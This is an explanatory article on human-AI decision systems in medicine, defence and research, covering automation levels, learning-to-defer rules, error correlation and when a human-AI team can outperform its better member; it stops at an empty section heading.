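# Human-AI decision systems in medicine, defence and scientific research: roles, over-reliance and accountability

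## What a human-AI decision system is

A human-AI decision system, or hybrid decision system, is an arrangement in which a person and an AI system both contribute to the same decision. Hospitals, armed forces and research groups use them. Psychologists and engineers have studied how to divide work between people and machines since the mid-twentieth century, at first for air traffic control, and much of today's vocabulary comes from that research.

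Breast screening is a simple example. Software trained on earlier images scores how suspicious a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) looks and marks the area that raised the score. A radiologist also reads the image, perhaps alongside the woman's older ones, and makes the final decision on whether to call her back for more tests.

In a military headquarters, the software acts at an earlier stage. It searches drone video, intercepted signals and old records for a pattern that analysts have specified, then outputs a location and a proposed target. An officer has to judge whether the software has identified the building correctly, whether the law permits a strike, who else is nearby, and whether to go ahead. The officer may never see most of the raw data behind the proposal.

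In mathematics, a person may pick a problem and have a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate new text, draft a candidate proof. The mathematician then reads the proof line by line, or has it translated into a formal language in which a separate program can check every step, and decides whether to accept it.

### Better than whom?

People who praise human-AI decision systems often don't say what they are comparing them with. Let H be the accuracy of the person alone, A the accuracy of the AI alone, and T the accuracy of the two together. Augmentation means that the two together are more accurate than the person alone (T > H). Synergy, which many papers call complementarity, means that they are more accurate than either one alone (T > H and T > A).

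Suppose a radiologist alone classifies 80 of 100 scans correctly and the software alone classifies 90 correctly. If the radiologist gets 86 right with the software's help, that is augmentation, although by this crude count the hospital would do better to use the software alone. Synergy requires a joint score above 90. Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026) report in *Addressing the Synergy Gap* that AI assistance typically improves on the person working alone, but that studies demonstrating synergy are still rare. A headline that AI "helps doctors" usually refers to augmentation.

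### Who has the last word

A second set of terms describes who has authority over a decision. Decision support is software that gathers information, ranks options or recommends one, but leaves the formal decision to a person. A system has a human in the loop if a person must approve each decision before it takes effect, and a human on the loop if the machine acts unless a supervising person stops it. A decision is delegated when the machine's choice takes effect without anyone's approval, so a human on the loop is supervising delegated decisions.

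The standard reference for these gradations is *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which sets out a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. Its scale for choosing a decision or action has ten levels, which Gawron (2019) reproduces in *Automation in Aviation*. The right-hand column below matches the terms used here to the scale and is not part of the original.

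| Level | What the computer does | Present term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance | Unaided human decision |
| 2–4 | Offers all the options, narrows them to a few, or suggests one | Decision support |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Human in the loop |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Human on the loop |
| 7–9 | Acts, then informs the person always (7), if asked (8), or if the computer so decides (9) | Delegation |
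| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | Full delegation |

A person is also in the loop at levels 2 to 4, where nothing happens until somebody chooses. The step from level 5 to level 6 is probably the most important on the scale, though it looks small. If an officer is distracted, overloaded or unsure and does nothing, the action goes ahead at level 6 but not at level 5.

Parasuraman and his co-authors also separated four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. A system can have a different level of automation for each. The targeting software described above may collect and analyse information almost unsupervised but operate at level 4 when selecting a target. The statement "a human makes the decision" is then true of the third function, but it does not show how much the first two had already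 narrowed the choice by the time the officer saw a short list.

### Where the idea came from

In 1951 ten psychologists under Paul Fitts of Ohio State University tried to work out what people should still do in the air traffic control of the future. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, considered four possibilities, from full automation to human control with better displays and computers. To help choose among them they drew up a comparison that engineers still call the Fitts list. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint its 11 statements. People surpassed the machines of the day at

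- detecting faint light or sound
- perceiving patterns
- improvising and using flexible procedures
- storing a great deal of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part
- reasoning inductively
- exercising judgement.

Machines surpassed people at

- responding quickly and applying great force smoothly and precisely
- repetitive, routine tasks
- storing information briefly and then erasing it completely
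- reasoning deductively, including computation
- doing many different things at once.

Read literally, the list is a rule to automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. But Fitts and his colleagues warned that nobody could foresee what machines engineers would later build, and they were right. The list rated people better at bulk storage and at perceiving patterns, but computers took over bulk storage long ago, and hospitals now use software to perceive patterns in mammograms.

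Their conclusion that people are poor monitors has aged better, and it applies to a human on the loop, whose job is to monitor a machine. They wrote that during long stretches of inactivity people grow bored and inattentive and sometimes fall asleep. Someone who is supposed to take over in an emergency also needs to know the traffic picture at that moment and shortly before it, which a bored monitor does not. They therefore proposed that machines should monitor people instead, for instance by making it impossible for a controller to assign two aircraft to the same block of space.

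Nine years later, in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) described a relationship closer than a division of jobs. He compared it to that of the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can live without the other. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. Computers would do the routine work in between, such as testing models against data, plotting graphs and running simulations. People would also handle very improbable situations, which Licklider thought were together too common to neglect.

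Licklider admitted that his evidence was slight. In 1957 he recorded how he spent his working hours, with himself as the only subject, and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once needed several hours to put six sets of experimental results into comparable form, and a few seconds to compare them. He argued that a computer could take over this preparatory work.

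Licklider distinguished the symbiosis he proposed from systems in which people do only what engineers have failed to automate. He regarded those as automatic systems that had fallen short of their goal, with the human operator there more to help than to be helped. He was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, and thought the period of partnership before then might last 10 years or 500.

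Chess players later tried the idea in public. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue computer by 3½–2½ in 1997 (Friedel, 2026, *Kasparov on machine intelligence*). The next year, in León, Spain, he played a match in which each player had a PC running chess software beside the board. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov wrote that the aim was to combine the best of man and machine. The match ended 3–3, and he attributed the draw to the machines cancelling out his advantage in calculating tactics.

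In 2005 the website Playchess.com held a "freestyle" chess tournament, open to any mixture of people and computers. A strong player with a weak laptop could beat Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, and several grandmasters entered with computers. The winners were two American amateurs running three computers at once. Garry Kasparov credited their skill in steering the machines to look deeply into positions. In a passage reprinted in *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess*, he ranked a weak player with a machine and a good process above a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

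That result was achieved with the engines of 2005. The human players contributed strategic guidance and a sense of where to look, and a stronger engine needs less of both. Kasparov's later book, quoted in Collins's *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*, treats the contest between people and machines as finished, with machines ahead for the rest of history. This leaves open whether a person can still add something to an engine. But a player who overrules a program that plays better than any human will usually be wrong, so the team's advantage over the engine alone should shrink towards nothing as the engine improves, and the human could even become a handicap. Chess therefore shows that synergy can exist but gives little reason to expect it to last.

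*Hybrid Intelligence* (Dellermann, Ebel and colleagues, 2019), a paper from information systems research, gives the most ambitious definition. It defines hybrid intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals by combining human and artificial intelligence. The human and the AI must work on the task collectively, so that what each does depends on the other, reach results that neither could have reached separately, and keep improving by learning from each other. The paper's main example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which learned from the moves of human experts and then played moves that experts learned from.

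*Conceptualization and Framework of Hybrid Intelligence Systems* (2020) objects that the third condition, mutual learning, would exclude most systems that combine people and machines. One example is *Teachable Machine*, a tool with which a user trains a simple image or sound classifier by feeding it examples. It would fail the condition because the user learns nothing new by teaching it. Akata and colleagues, whose rival definition *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022) quotes, drop mutual learning and ask instead that the machine augment people rather than replace them. They still require the pair to reach goals that neither could reach alone.

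Both definitions require the combination to succeed. A doctor and a program that together do worse than the program alone would not count as hybrid intelligence, yet those are the cases a hospital most needs to know about. Wilson, Lakshmanan and colleagues, in *A Crossroads for Hybrid Human-Machine decision-making*, avoid this problem by describing hybrid decision-making as an approach that *aims* to blend human and machine decision processes towards a shared goal. The term "hybrid decision system" also describes an arrangement, whatever its results.

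### The assumption they share

Fitts, Licklider, Kasparov and Dellermann disagree about a good deal, but all of them start from the idea that people and machines are good at different things, which is plainly true of many tasks. Most also suppose that these strengths will add up when the two work together, but that is a hypothesis, and there are reasons to doubt it.

Early writers mostly gave the person and the machine different jobs. If a computer plots the graph and a scientist interprets it, their strengths combine easily. When both read the same mammogram, they answer the same question. If they disagree, somebody has to decide which is right, and neither Fitts's list nor Licklider's essay supplies a method for that. The gain from combining them also depends on error correlation, the degree to which person and machine fail on the same cases, because a second reader who misses the same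 tumours as the first adds nothing.

Critics of the Fitts list, whose arguments de Winter and Dodou review, also warn of a "substitution myth", the belief that a machine can take over one function and leave the rest of the work unchanged. They argue that using a computer's strength changes the person's job and creates new strengths and weaknesses, often unplanned, rather than removing a human weakness. De Winter and Dodou still defend the list as a simple theory that captures the main regularity of automation, which is that designers automate what machines do better. That seems right as an account of what designers do, but it doesn't establish whether people will do the remaining work well.

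*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an early experiment in which 30 subjects completed simulation trials at various levels of automation. Performance was significantly worse when the person and the system generated options jointly than when either did so alone. This shows that pairing a person with a system can reduce performance, though a single simulated task with so few subjects cannot settle whether it does so in medicine or defence.

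HACID, an EU-funded research project, combines the independent answers of several experts and an AI system. In *Hybrid collective intelligence*, an article from the EU's research-results service, CORDIS, project coordinator Vito Trianni says that in medical diagnosis the combination produced "a real synergy" beyond either humans or AI alone. Trianni is describing his own project, and a group of experts differs from a single doctor using AI, but trials can test his claim.

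### Why medicine, defence and research

Turchi and colleagues list features of a setting that affect how best to combine humans and AI, including the time available and how clearly anyone can specify the problem. Medicine, defence and research differ widely on both, and also in how soon errors are discovered and who suffers from them.

A radiologist who wrongly clears a mammogram may learn of the error months or years later, when the patient returns with symptoms or for her next screening, or may never learn of it. The patient bears the harm. Reading the image takes little time, but a hospital can add a second reader or order another test. Because clinics keep records and follow up with patients, researchers can eventually count the errors. This makes medicine the best place to measure whether a clinician and an AI system together perform better than either does alone.

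People making military decisions may have weeks to plan or only a few seconds to act, and nobody can undo a strike. The explosion is visible at once, but people may dispute for years whether it hit the right targets, because the evidence is under rubble or in secret files. Most people killed by an error had no part in making it and no say in how the system works. A responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which no person had enough control or knowledge to be fairly blamed, would therefore matter most in defence.

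Mathematicians can usually take their time checking a candidate proof. They can spend months on it, consult colleagues, or run it through a formal checker, and a false step harms few people beyond those who wasted time on it. In laboratory science, checking a result may mean repeating an expensive experiment, and a false published finding about a drug can affect how patients are treated.

These differences affect whether the system combines the strengths of the person and the machine. A person learns when to trust a machine by finding out when it was wrong. The mathematician with a formal checker can find out the same day, but the radiologist may have to wait two years, and the officer may never find out.

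## Ways to divide a decision between a person and a machine

A hospital that buys software to read mammograms must decide whether the radiologist sees its output before she looks at the image, after she has made up her mind, on some images only, or never. This choice affects which errors get through, even when the software is the same. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three basic workflows: a machine assists a person who decides, a rule combines the person's and the machine's answers, or a rule assigns each case to either the person or the machine. In practice, these branch into at least seven arrangements.

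### Advice before or after the person's own judgement

Most often the machine advises and the person decides, as when a radiologist reads a mammogram that software has already marked. The typical failure is automation bias, in which the radiologist follows a wrong mark or stops searching after checking the marked area. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) cites a finding by Tschandl and colleagues that AI systems can mislead even initially confident physicians into a wrong diagnosis.

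The hospital can also reverse the order. The radiologist reads the unmarked image and records a decision, then sees the machine's answer and may revise. She still makes the final decision, and the hospital can later use the record of her unaided decision to check whether the advice helped. This takes longer and risks the opposite failure, since someone who has committed to an answer may defend it even when the machine is right. Turchi and colleagues mention a variant in which the machine points out possible problems with a decision the person proposes.

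The order in which the person and the machine answer can vary from case to case. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) discusses systems in which the person always decides and a rule controls only what she sees. In a method by Ma and colleagues, a program uses similar cases with known answers to estimate how likely the person is to be right, then compares that estimate with the machine's confidence. If the estimate is higher, the program either shows an explanation without a recommendation or withholds the recommendation until she has answered.

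### An independent second reader

A radiologist and software can read the same image without seeing each other's answer, and a fixed rule then combines their answers. The rule might be to recall the patient if either reader flags the image, to recall the patient only if both readers flag it, or to send disagreements to a third reader.

Suppose a person and a machine read the same scans, each misses 10 of every 100 cancers, and a patient is recalled if either one flags a scan. Together they miss 1 cancer in 100 if their misses are independent, but 10 in 100 if they both miss the same ones. Shared errors are the typical failure of this arrangement, because they produce no disagreement and so nobody takes another look.

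### Options and vetoes

A machine can also generate options for a person to choose from. Given a goal and some data, it produces a short list of routes, diagnoses or candidate molecules. This is quick because nobody has to come up with the alternatives. People can reject a bad option fairly easily, but nothing prompts them to look for a missing one. If the machine lists five diagnoses and the correct one would have been sixth, the doctor will choose wrongly unless she thinks of it herself.

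At level 6 on the scale of Parasuraman and his co-authors, the machine announces an action and carries it out unless a person vetoes it within a time limit. A supervisor who cannot check the evidence in time lets every action through, and the log looks the same as if she had checked each one and agreed.

### Sorting cases: learning to defer

Under deferral, the machine decides some cases and passes the rest to a person. On online platforms, for example, software removes posts that plainly break the rules and moderators judge the ambiguous ones. Trials of breast screening have used similar sorting.

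In the simplest version, a program scores each case from 0 to 1, answers "no" below a lower threshold and "yes" above an upper one, and passes the rest to a person (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017, *Predict Responsibly*).

Programs that can decline to answer go back at least to C. K. Chow's work on character recognition in 1957. In the older method, called rejection learning, the program hands a case to a person whenever its confidence is too low. Madras and colleagues pointed out that this ignores who receives the case. They imagine a program that detects melanoma but does badly on the unpigmented kind. If the doctor is even worse at those cases, the patient is better off with the machine's uncertain answer. Rejection learning is right only when the person's expected error is the same on every case. Their alternative, learning to defer, takes into account both the machine's errors and the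 person's.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the aim as a single quantity to minimise:

L = E[ 1(h(x) ≠ y) · 1(r(x) = 0) + 1(m ≠ y) · 1(r(x) = 1) ]

Here x is the case, y the correct answer, h(x) the machine's answer and m the person's. The rule r(x) is 0 when the machine decides the case and 1 when the person does. The expression 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over all cases. So L is the share of all cases that the machine decides wrongly plus the share that the person decides wrongly.

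The ideal rule follows in a few steps. Take one case. If the machine keeps it, the best it can do is give the most probable answer, and its chance of error is 1 minus that answer's probability. If the person gets the case, the chance of error is 1 minus her probability of being right on it. Each case adds its own term to the average, so L is smallest when the rule picks the smaller chance of error every time. The rule therefore defers when

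P(m = y | x) > max over k of P(y = k | x),

that is, when the person's chance of being right on this case exceeds the machine's highest class probability. At a tie the expected error is the same either way. Mozannar and Sontag send ties to the person, and Nalisnick and colleagues leave them with the machine.

Deferring a case to a person helps when she has information the machine lacks, such as a conversation with the patient, or when the machine's probabilities are imperfect. If those probabilities were perfect and she saw only the same image, she couldn't be more accurate than the machine, because nobody can do better than naming the most probable answer.

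Consulting the person also takes up her time, so Mozannar and Sontag allow for a penalty c each time the system does it. Under their rule, the system then defers to her only when her chance of being right, minus c, is higher than the machine's.

One method treats "defer" as one more possible answer during training, so that a single network learns both the task and when to pass a case to the person. An alternative is to train the machine on its own, model the person separately and compare the two confidences, but a small model trained that way wastes capacity on cases the person would have handled. In a test on photographs of ten kinds of object, with only 2,000 training images, joint training gave a system accuracy of 70.12 per cent, against 62.33 per cent for the separate method. The test used a simulated expert that was always right on five of the kinds and guessed on the rest.

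### A worked example

Suppose that 1,000 scans fall into four types, and that everybody knows how often the machine and the radiologist are right on each type. The figures are invented.

| Type of scan | Number | Machine right | Radiologist right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 700 | 99% | 97% |
| Dense tissue | 150 | 90% | 94% |
| Earlier surgery | 100 | 70% | 90% |
| Unusual lesion | 50 | 60% | 50% |

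The ideal rule sends the radiologist the dense-tissue and earlier-surgery scans. If the threshold is raised so that she must be better than the machine by more than 10 percentage points, she receives only the earlier-surgery scans.

| Rule | Scans she reads | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|
| Machine decides everything | 0 | 72 |
| Radiologist decides everything | 1,000 | 65 |
| Defer if she is more likely to be right | 250 | 46 |
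| Defer if she is better by more than 10 points | 100 | 52 |
| Defer if the machine's confidence is below 95% | 300 | 51 |

Both deferral thresholds achieve synergy, since they result in 52 and 46 errors, compared with 65 for the radiologist alone and 72 for the machine alone. Under the stricter threshold, the radiologist reads 100 scans and avoids 20 of the machine's errors, or one for every five scans. The looser threshold adds 150 readings and avoids another six errors, or one for every 25 scans. Whether the extra readings are worthwhile depends on what else the radiologist could do with the time, which the charge c represents. A 10-point threshold sets c at a tenth of an error per reading.

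The last row shows rejection learning. It sends her more scans than the ideal rule does but results in five more errors, because it sends her the unusual lesions and she does worse on those.

This count gives all errors equal weight, although a missed cancer is worse than an unnecessary recall. Mozannar and Sontag's general objective lets the designer weight some errors more heavily than others, but it does not by itself ensure that errors are spread fairly across groups. In their test on tweets, a classifier wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English more often than other harmless tweets, with a gap in false-alarm rates of 0.226. A simulated expert had a gap of only 0.03. When the classifier and the expert divided the tweets by the separate-confidence method, the gap rose to 0.449.

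### What breaks the rule

The example assumed known percentages, but a real system has to estimate them. An estimate is calibrated if, among the cases where it gives the expert a 70 per cent chance of being right, she is right about 70 times in 100. Verma and Nalisnick tested Mozannar and Sontag's method and found that for 39.4 per cent of test images the implied chance of the expert being right was above 1. This happens because the method adds "defer" as an extra answer. If the network gives "defer" a share p of the total probability, the implied chance is p/(1 − p), which is above 1 whenever p is above one half. Verma and Nalisnick's design instead has a separate yes-or-no output for whether the expert is right. It reduced the average calibration error from 7.58 per cent (with the impossible values capped at 1) to 3.01 per cent, without reducing accuracy. A system can sort cases fairly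 well with poorly calibrated probabilities, but nobody can sensibly subtract a charge from them or use them to tell a doctor how much risk remains.

Calibration on average is also insufficient because, as Nalisnick and colleagues prove, the estimate must be fine-grained enough to separate the cases where the person is better from those where the machine is. In the example, suppose the system groups the last three types together as "difficult". On those 300 scans the radiologist is right about 85 per cent of the time and the machine about 78 per cent. Both figures are accurate, but a rule based on them sends all 300 to the radiologist and leads to 51 errors instead of 46.

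A deferral rule cannot use information that only the person has. If a woman has told the radiologist about a lump, the radiologist may be the better judge of that scan, but the rule has only the image and must rely on how well the radiologist does on similar images in general. Nalisnick and colleagues show that this generally leaves some extra error that better training on the same inputs cannot remove. The radiologist's extra information is a reason to consult her, but it also makes it hard to tell when to do so. However, a rule detailed enough to track all her strengths might absorb so much of her knowledge that the system no longer needed her.

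Data on the individual are also scarce. A developer may have hundreds of thousands of scans with known diagnoses, but far fewer that a particular radiologist has read. To address this, Mozannar and Sontag used human labels for 5,000 images to train a program that predicts where people err. They then applied its predictions to 50,000 more images. The combined system reached 96.29 per cent accuracy. The separate-confidence method reached 95.09 per cent, slightly below the simulated average annotator, who scored 95.22 per cent alone.

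A particular doctor can differ from the average annotator, though. Madras and colleagues argue that developers can pool records from many decision-makers, because people tend to err in similar ways. That seems reasonable for common weaknesses but useless for one peculiar to a single doctor. The shortage of records gets worse in the extension that *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes, because a rule that sends each case to the most suitable of several experts needs a record for each of them. The shortage also affects the research, where much of the evidence for deferral comes from simulated experts.

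A person's accuracy also changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy women they correctly cleared fell from 82.74 per cent in the early morning to 71.70 per cent in the late morning. The paper's system tracks how often the expert has recently been right and keeps more cases for itself when that accuracy drops. In tests with simulated experts modelled on three real image annotators, it beat a fixed rule by roughly 1 to 3 percentage points. Replaying the annotators' actual answers gave similar gains, though for one of the three the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick have not tested the system with working clinicians.

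The system learns about the expert only from the cases it passes to her, so if it rarely defers to her, it cannot detect that she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally passing her a case to check. They also warn that employers could use the system's records to monitor their staff.

### When sorting changes the person

The derivation assumed that the person's accuracy on one case doesn't depend on which other cases she receives, but deferral changes her whole caseload. In the example, she errs on 6.5 per cent of all scans but on 10 per cent of the 100 that reach her under the stricter threshold. A manager comparing the two figures might think she had got worse, even if only the mix of scans had changed. Her accuracy on difficult scans may also fall, because the 90 per cent figure was measured on lists where easy ones gave her some rest.

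When a machine defers a case to a person, designers must decide whether to show the machine's answer. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) reviews work by Bondi and colleagues, who found that showing the answer made people more likely to agree with it. But without it, the person faces the hardest cases with no help. The paper also cites a more encouraging experiment by Hemmer and colleagues, in which people felt more capable and more satisfied working on deferred cases than on randomly chosen ones.

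Dividing cases between a machine and a person also changes the mix of classes each one handles. Pesenti and colleagues tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, where the rarer of two classes made up 3.21 per cent of the training images. When the methods deferred about a tenth of all images, they deferred between 38 and 48 per cent of those in the rarer class. In a second test, on photographs of galaxies, the researchers removed most examples of one class from the training data, and that class then made up about 90 per cent of the images deferred by two of the methods.

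They then gave 226 people without special training 150 galaxy photographs each to sort into "smooth" and "non-smooth". One group saw an even mix, one saw 90 per cent smooth galaxies and one saw 90 per cent non-smooth. People classified smooth galaxies correctly 72 per cent of the time in the even mix, 62 per cent when nearly all were smooth, and 79 per cent when few were. The group alone had no significant effect on accuracy, but its interaction with galaxy type was very clear, with people doing worse on whichever type they saw most.

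This was somewhat surprising, because earlier studies of airport and cancer screening found the reverse, that people miss what is rare. Pesenti and colleagues tentatively suggest that people expect answers to vary, as in a multiple-choice test, and so switch to "non-smooth" without good reason after a long run of "smooth". The participants were lay people who got no feedback and no warning about the mix, so radiologists may behave differently. But the study shows that designers can't assume a person's accuracy on an unsorted caseload will hold on a sorted one.

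### Pooling several people and models

Pooling merges answers from several people or models, ideally collected before any of them is shown the others'. For example, astronomers have combined volunteers' classifications with a neural network's to identify supernovae.

One method, by Kerrigan and colleagues, starts from the machine's probabilities and adjusts them according to the person's track record. Suppose the software gives a 30 per cent chance of cancer and the radiologist says "cancer". Her record shows that she says so for 80 per cent of cancers and 10 per cent of healthy women. The pooled probability is

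(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.77.

The calculation is valid only if her verdict and the machine's are independent once the true answer is fixed. If both rely on the same shadow in the image, the formula counts that evidence twice and its result is overconfident. Nalisnick and colleagues tested this with 28,997 human classifications of everyday images. Improving the machine's calibration did not improve the pooled prediction, and the best-calibrated version never gave the best one. They then simulated a person judging skin lesions from the patient's age, sex and the lesion's location, while the machine used only the image. With this separate evidence, the best-calibrated machine gave the best pooled prediction.

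Information that only the person has makes deferral harder but helps with pooling, because her answer can reflect it and no rule is needed to predict when she has it. Pooling does, however, require her to read every case.

Pooling can also produce an answer that neither member gave. If a radiologist measures a tumour at 18 mm, the software measures it at 24 mm, and the true size is 20 mm, choosing the better answer leaves an error of 2 mm, while averaging leaves 1 mm. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) proves that a rule that only selects one of the answers can never beat the better answer on any single case. For yes-or-no questions, averaging two probabilities can't beat it either, because the average lies between them. Beating the better answer on each case is a much stricter benchmark than synergy, because it compares the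 team with an imaginary judge who always knows which answer is better. The deferral rule in the earlier example fails this benchmark but still makes fewer errors than either member alone.

Many medical questions have no fixed list of possible answers, so doctors' responses can't simply be averaged. *Hybrid Collective Intelligence for Decision Support in Complex Open-Ended Domains* (Trianni and colleagues, 2023) describes the HACID project's method for such questions. Doctors independently submit ranked diagnoses in their own words. Software matches these to entries in SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of clinical terms, and gives more weight to diagnoses that many doctors support. It may also add related diagnoses that nobody named. The typical failure is herding, where people copy one another and a single mistake looks like a consensus. Trianni and colleagues want diverse answers for this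 reason, but they also propose letting users interact, which could reintroduce herding.

### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Time the person needs | What the person sees | Who can catch whose error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine advises, person decides | One reading per case, plus weighing the advice | Case and machine's answer together | Each can correct the other, unless the advice steers her reading |
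| Person commits first | A full reading, then a second look | Case alone, then machine's answer | Each can correct the other, if she is willing to revise |
| Independent second reader | A full reading, plus a third reader for disputes | Case alone | Disagreement exposes either one's error, but not a shared one |
| Machine sorts cases | Only the deferred cases | Deferred cases, usually without an answer | Nobody checks the machine on what it keeps or the person on what she gets |
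| Machine generates options | Comparing a short list | The list, and perhaps the reasons for it | She can reject a bad option but may not notice a missing one |
| Machine acts, person can veto | Constant attention, little time per action | The announced action | She can stop the machine if she is quick enough |
| Several people and models pooled | Several full readings | Case alone, ideally | The majority can outweigh one member's error, but not a shared one |

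Only sorting, options and vetoes could save people a lot of time, and they do so by removing a check. Hospitals and armies also combine arrangements. For example, a screening service might let software clear the easy scans and then display its marks on the rest. The radiologist would then get the software's advice mainly on the scans where it is least reliable.

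## When a human-AI team beats its better member

A hospital with accurate software needs to know whether a radiologist who can overrule it makes the decisions better or worse. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the test for synergy as

L_team < min(L_human, L_AI).

L is the loss, a measure of how badly a set of decisions turned out. If the loss is the share of decisions that were wrong, this condition is the same as the earlier one, that T exceeds both H and A.

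### An example with 100 scans

Suppose a radiologist and an AI system each answer yes or no on the same 100 scans. She is right on 80 and the AI on 85. Both are right on 70, only she is right on 10, only the AI is right on 15, and neither is right on 5.

She and the AI disagree on 25 scans. If she accepts every answer they share and settles the disagreements herself, the team scores 70 plus the number she settles correctly. Even with perfect judgement the team can't score more than 95, because both are wrong on the other five scans. To beat the AI alone, she must settle more than 15 of the 25 disagreements correctly, because she would get 15 right by always siding with the AI. If she tossed a coin, the team would average 82.5, which is better than she does alone but worse than the AI.

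The table compares this pair with two others. In the second, the radiologist and the AI are as accurate as before but mostly misread the same scans. In the third, the AI reads 95 scans correctly.

| | First pair | Overlapping errors | Better AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 70 | 78 | 78 |
| Only the radiologist right | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Only the AI right | 15 | 7 | 17 |
| Neither right | 5 | 13 | 3 |
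| AI alone | 85 | 85 | 95 |
| Ceiling for the team | 95 | 87 | 97 |
| Needed to beat the AI | more than 15 of 25 | more than 7 of 9 | more than 17 of 19 |

If their errors overlapped, perfect judgement would let her read only two more scans correctly than the AI, and she could make at most one mistake in nine disagreements and still beat it. With the better AI, she could make at most one in 19.

The third column shows the effect of improving the model while the person's skill stays the same. Suppose the radiologist settles 72 per cent of disagreements correctly with either AI. The team scores 88 with the first AI, three points above that AI alone, and about 92 with the better one, three points below that AI alone. The better AI makes the team more accurate and helps her more than the first did, but the team would now score higher if she never overruled it.

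Less overlap in errors would help, but only up to a point. An AI that is right on 95 scans leaves five errors to correct. Even if the radiologist were right on all five, she would have to settle more than 20 of their 25 disagreements correctly for the team to beat the AI. If the AI were right on 99, she could correct at most one error, and the team would beat the AI only if she settled all 21 disagreements correctly.

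A finding of synergy therefore applies only to the version of the software it was measured with, and a hospital would have to measure again after an upgrade. The radiologist's best policy also shifts towards overruling the software rarely and only on strong grounds. That makes her more of a monitor, a job Fitts and his colleagues thought people did badly.

The arithmetic still allows a team to beat its better member in some cases. A person who has information that the software lacks can be right more often when she overrules it. And where a question has many possible answers, a discussion may lead to one that neither member started with, which raises the limit on how well the team can do.

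### How much overlap is too much?

Error correlation puts a number on the overlap. For the error rates e_H of the human and e_M of the machine, it is

ρ = [P(both wrong) − e_H · e_M] / √[e_H(1 − e_H) · e_M(1 − e_M)].

The numerator is the rate at which both members are actually wrong minus the rate expected if their errors were independent. The denominator scales the result so that 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. For the first pair, ρ is (0.05 − 0.03) / 0.143, or about 0.14. It is about 0.70 for the pair with overlapping errors and 0.23 for the pair with the better AI. This last pair has a low correlation but still has the highest threshold for beating its better member, so the gap in accuracy matters as well as the correlation.

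Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, state a theorem about where the limit lies. They consider every rule R that takes the two answers, ŷ_H and ŷ_M, along with a confidence for each, c_H and c_M, and returns a single answer. This covers picking the more confident member, averaging and deferral. According to the theorem, there is a threshold ρ* such that some rule satisfies

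P( R(ŷ_H, ŷ_M, c_H, c_M) = y ) > max(a_H, a_M)

if and only if ρ < ρ*. Here y is the correct answer and a_H and a_M are the two accuracies. At or above the threshold no rule of this kind can beat the better member, however clever it is. When both members have the same accuracy a, only slightly better than chance, the threshold is roughly a. Two members who are each right 52 per cent of the time would then need an error correlation below about 0.52.

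A rule's accuracy is the share of cases on which both members are right, plus the share on which they disagree multiplied by q, the chance that the rule then picks the right answer. As in the example, synergy requires q to exceed the share of disagreements on which the better member is right, which was 15 in 25 for the first pair. Guo and colleagues assume that each member's confidence reflects a noisy internal signal. In their model, as errors become more correlated, a larger share of disagreements occurs on cases where both signals are weak. Both members are then close to guessing, so comparing their confidence reveals little about which is right, and q falls towards one half.

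The direction of this result is easier to believe than the number. If the two members are equally accurate, the threshold is exactly one half, and any confidence that carries some information about who is right should exceed it, even at a high correlation. The proof sketch includes a lower threshold but no derivation of it. The formula for ρ* also holds only near chance, as Guo and colleagues note. For two members who are each right 80 per cent of the time it gives 3.2, but a correlation can't exceed 1, so the formula can't be applied to the radiologist and her software.

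Their tests on real data are more useful. They paired 145 people's classifications of images into 16 categories with the outputs of 20 AI models, which gave 4,000 human-AI pairs. More possible answers allow more ways to err differently, and they estimate that the threshold shrinks to ρ*/√(K − 1) for K categories, or about 0.19 here. The 2,153 pairs below the threshold gained 4.2 per cent on average by combining their answers. The other 1,847 gained 0.3 per cent, which was indistinguishable from zero. Gains were also larger when the two members differed more in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, averaging 5.8 per cent in the third of pairs with the largest difference and 2.1 per cent in the third with the smallest.

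In those tests, a formula combined the human and machine answers. The theorem doesn't cover a doctor who discusses a case with a system and reaches a new diagnosis, and it doesn't predict how well people will do when they weigh the machine's answer themselves.

### Counting the overrides

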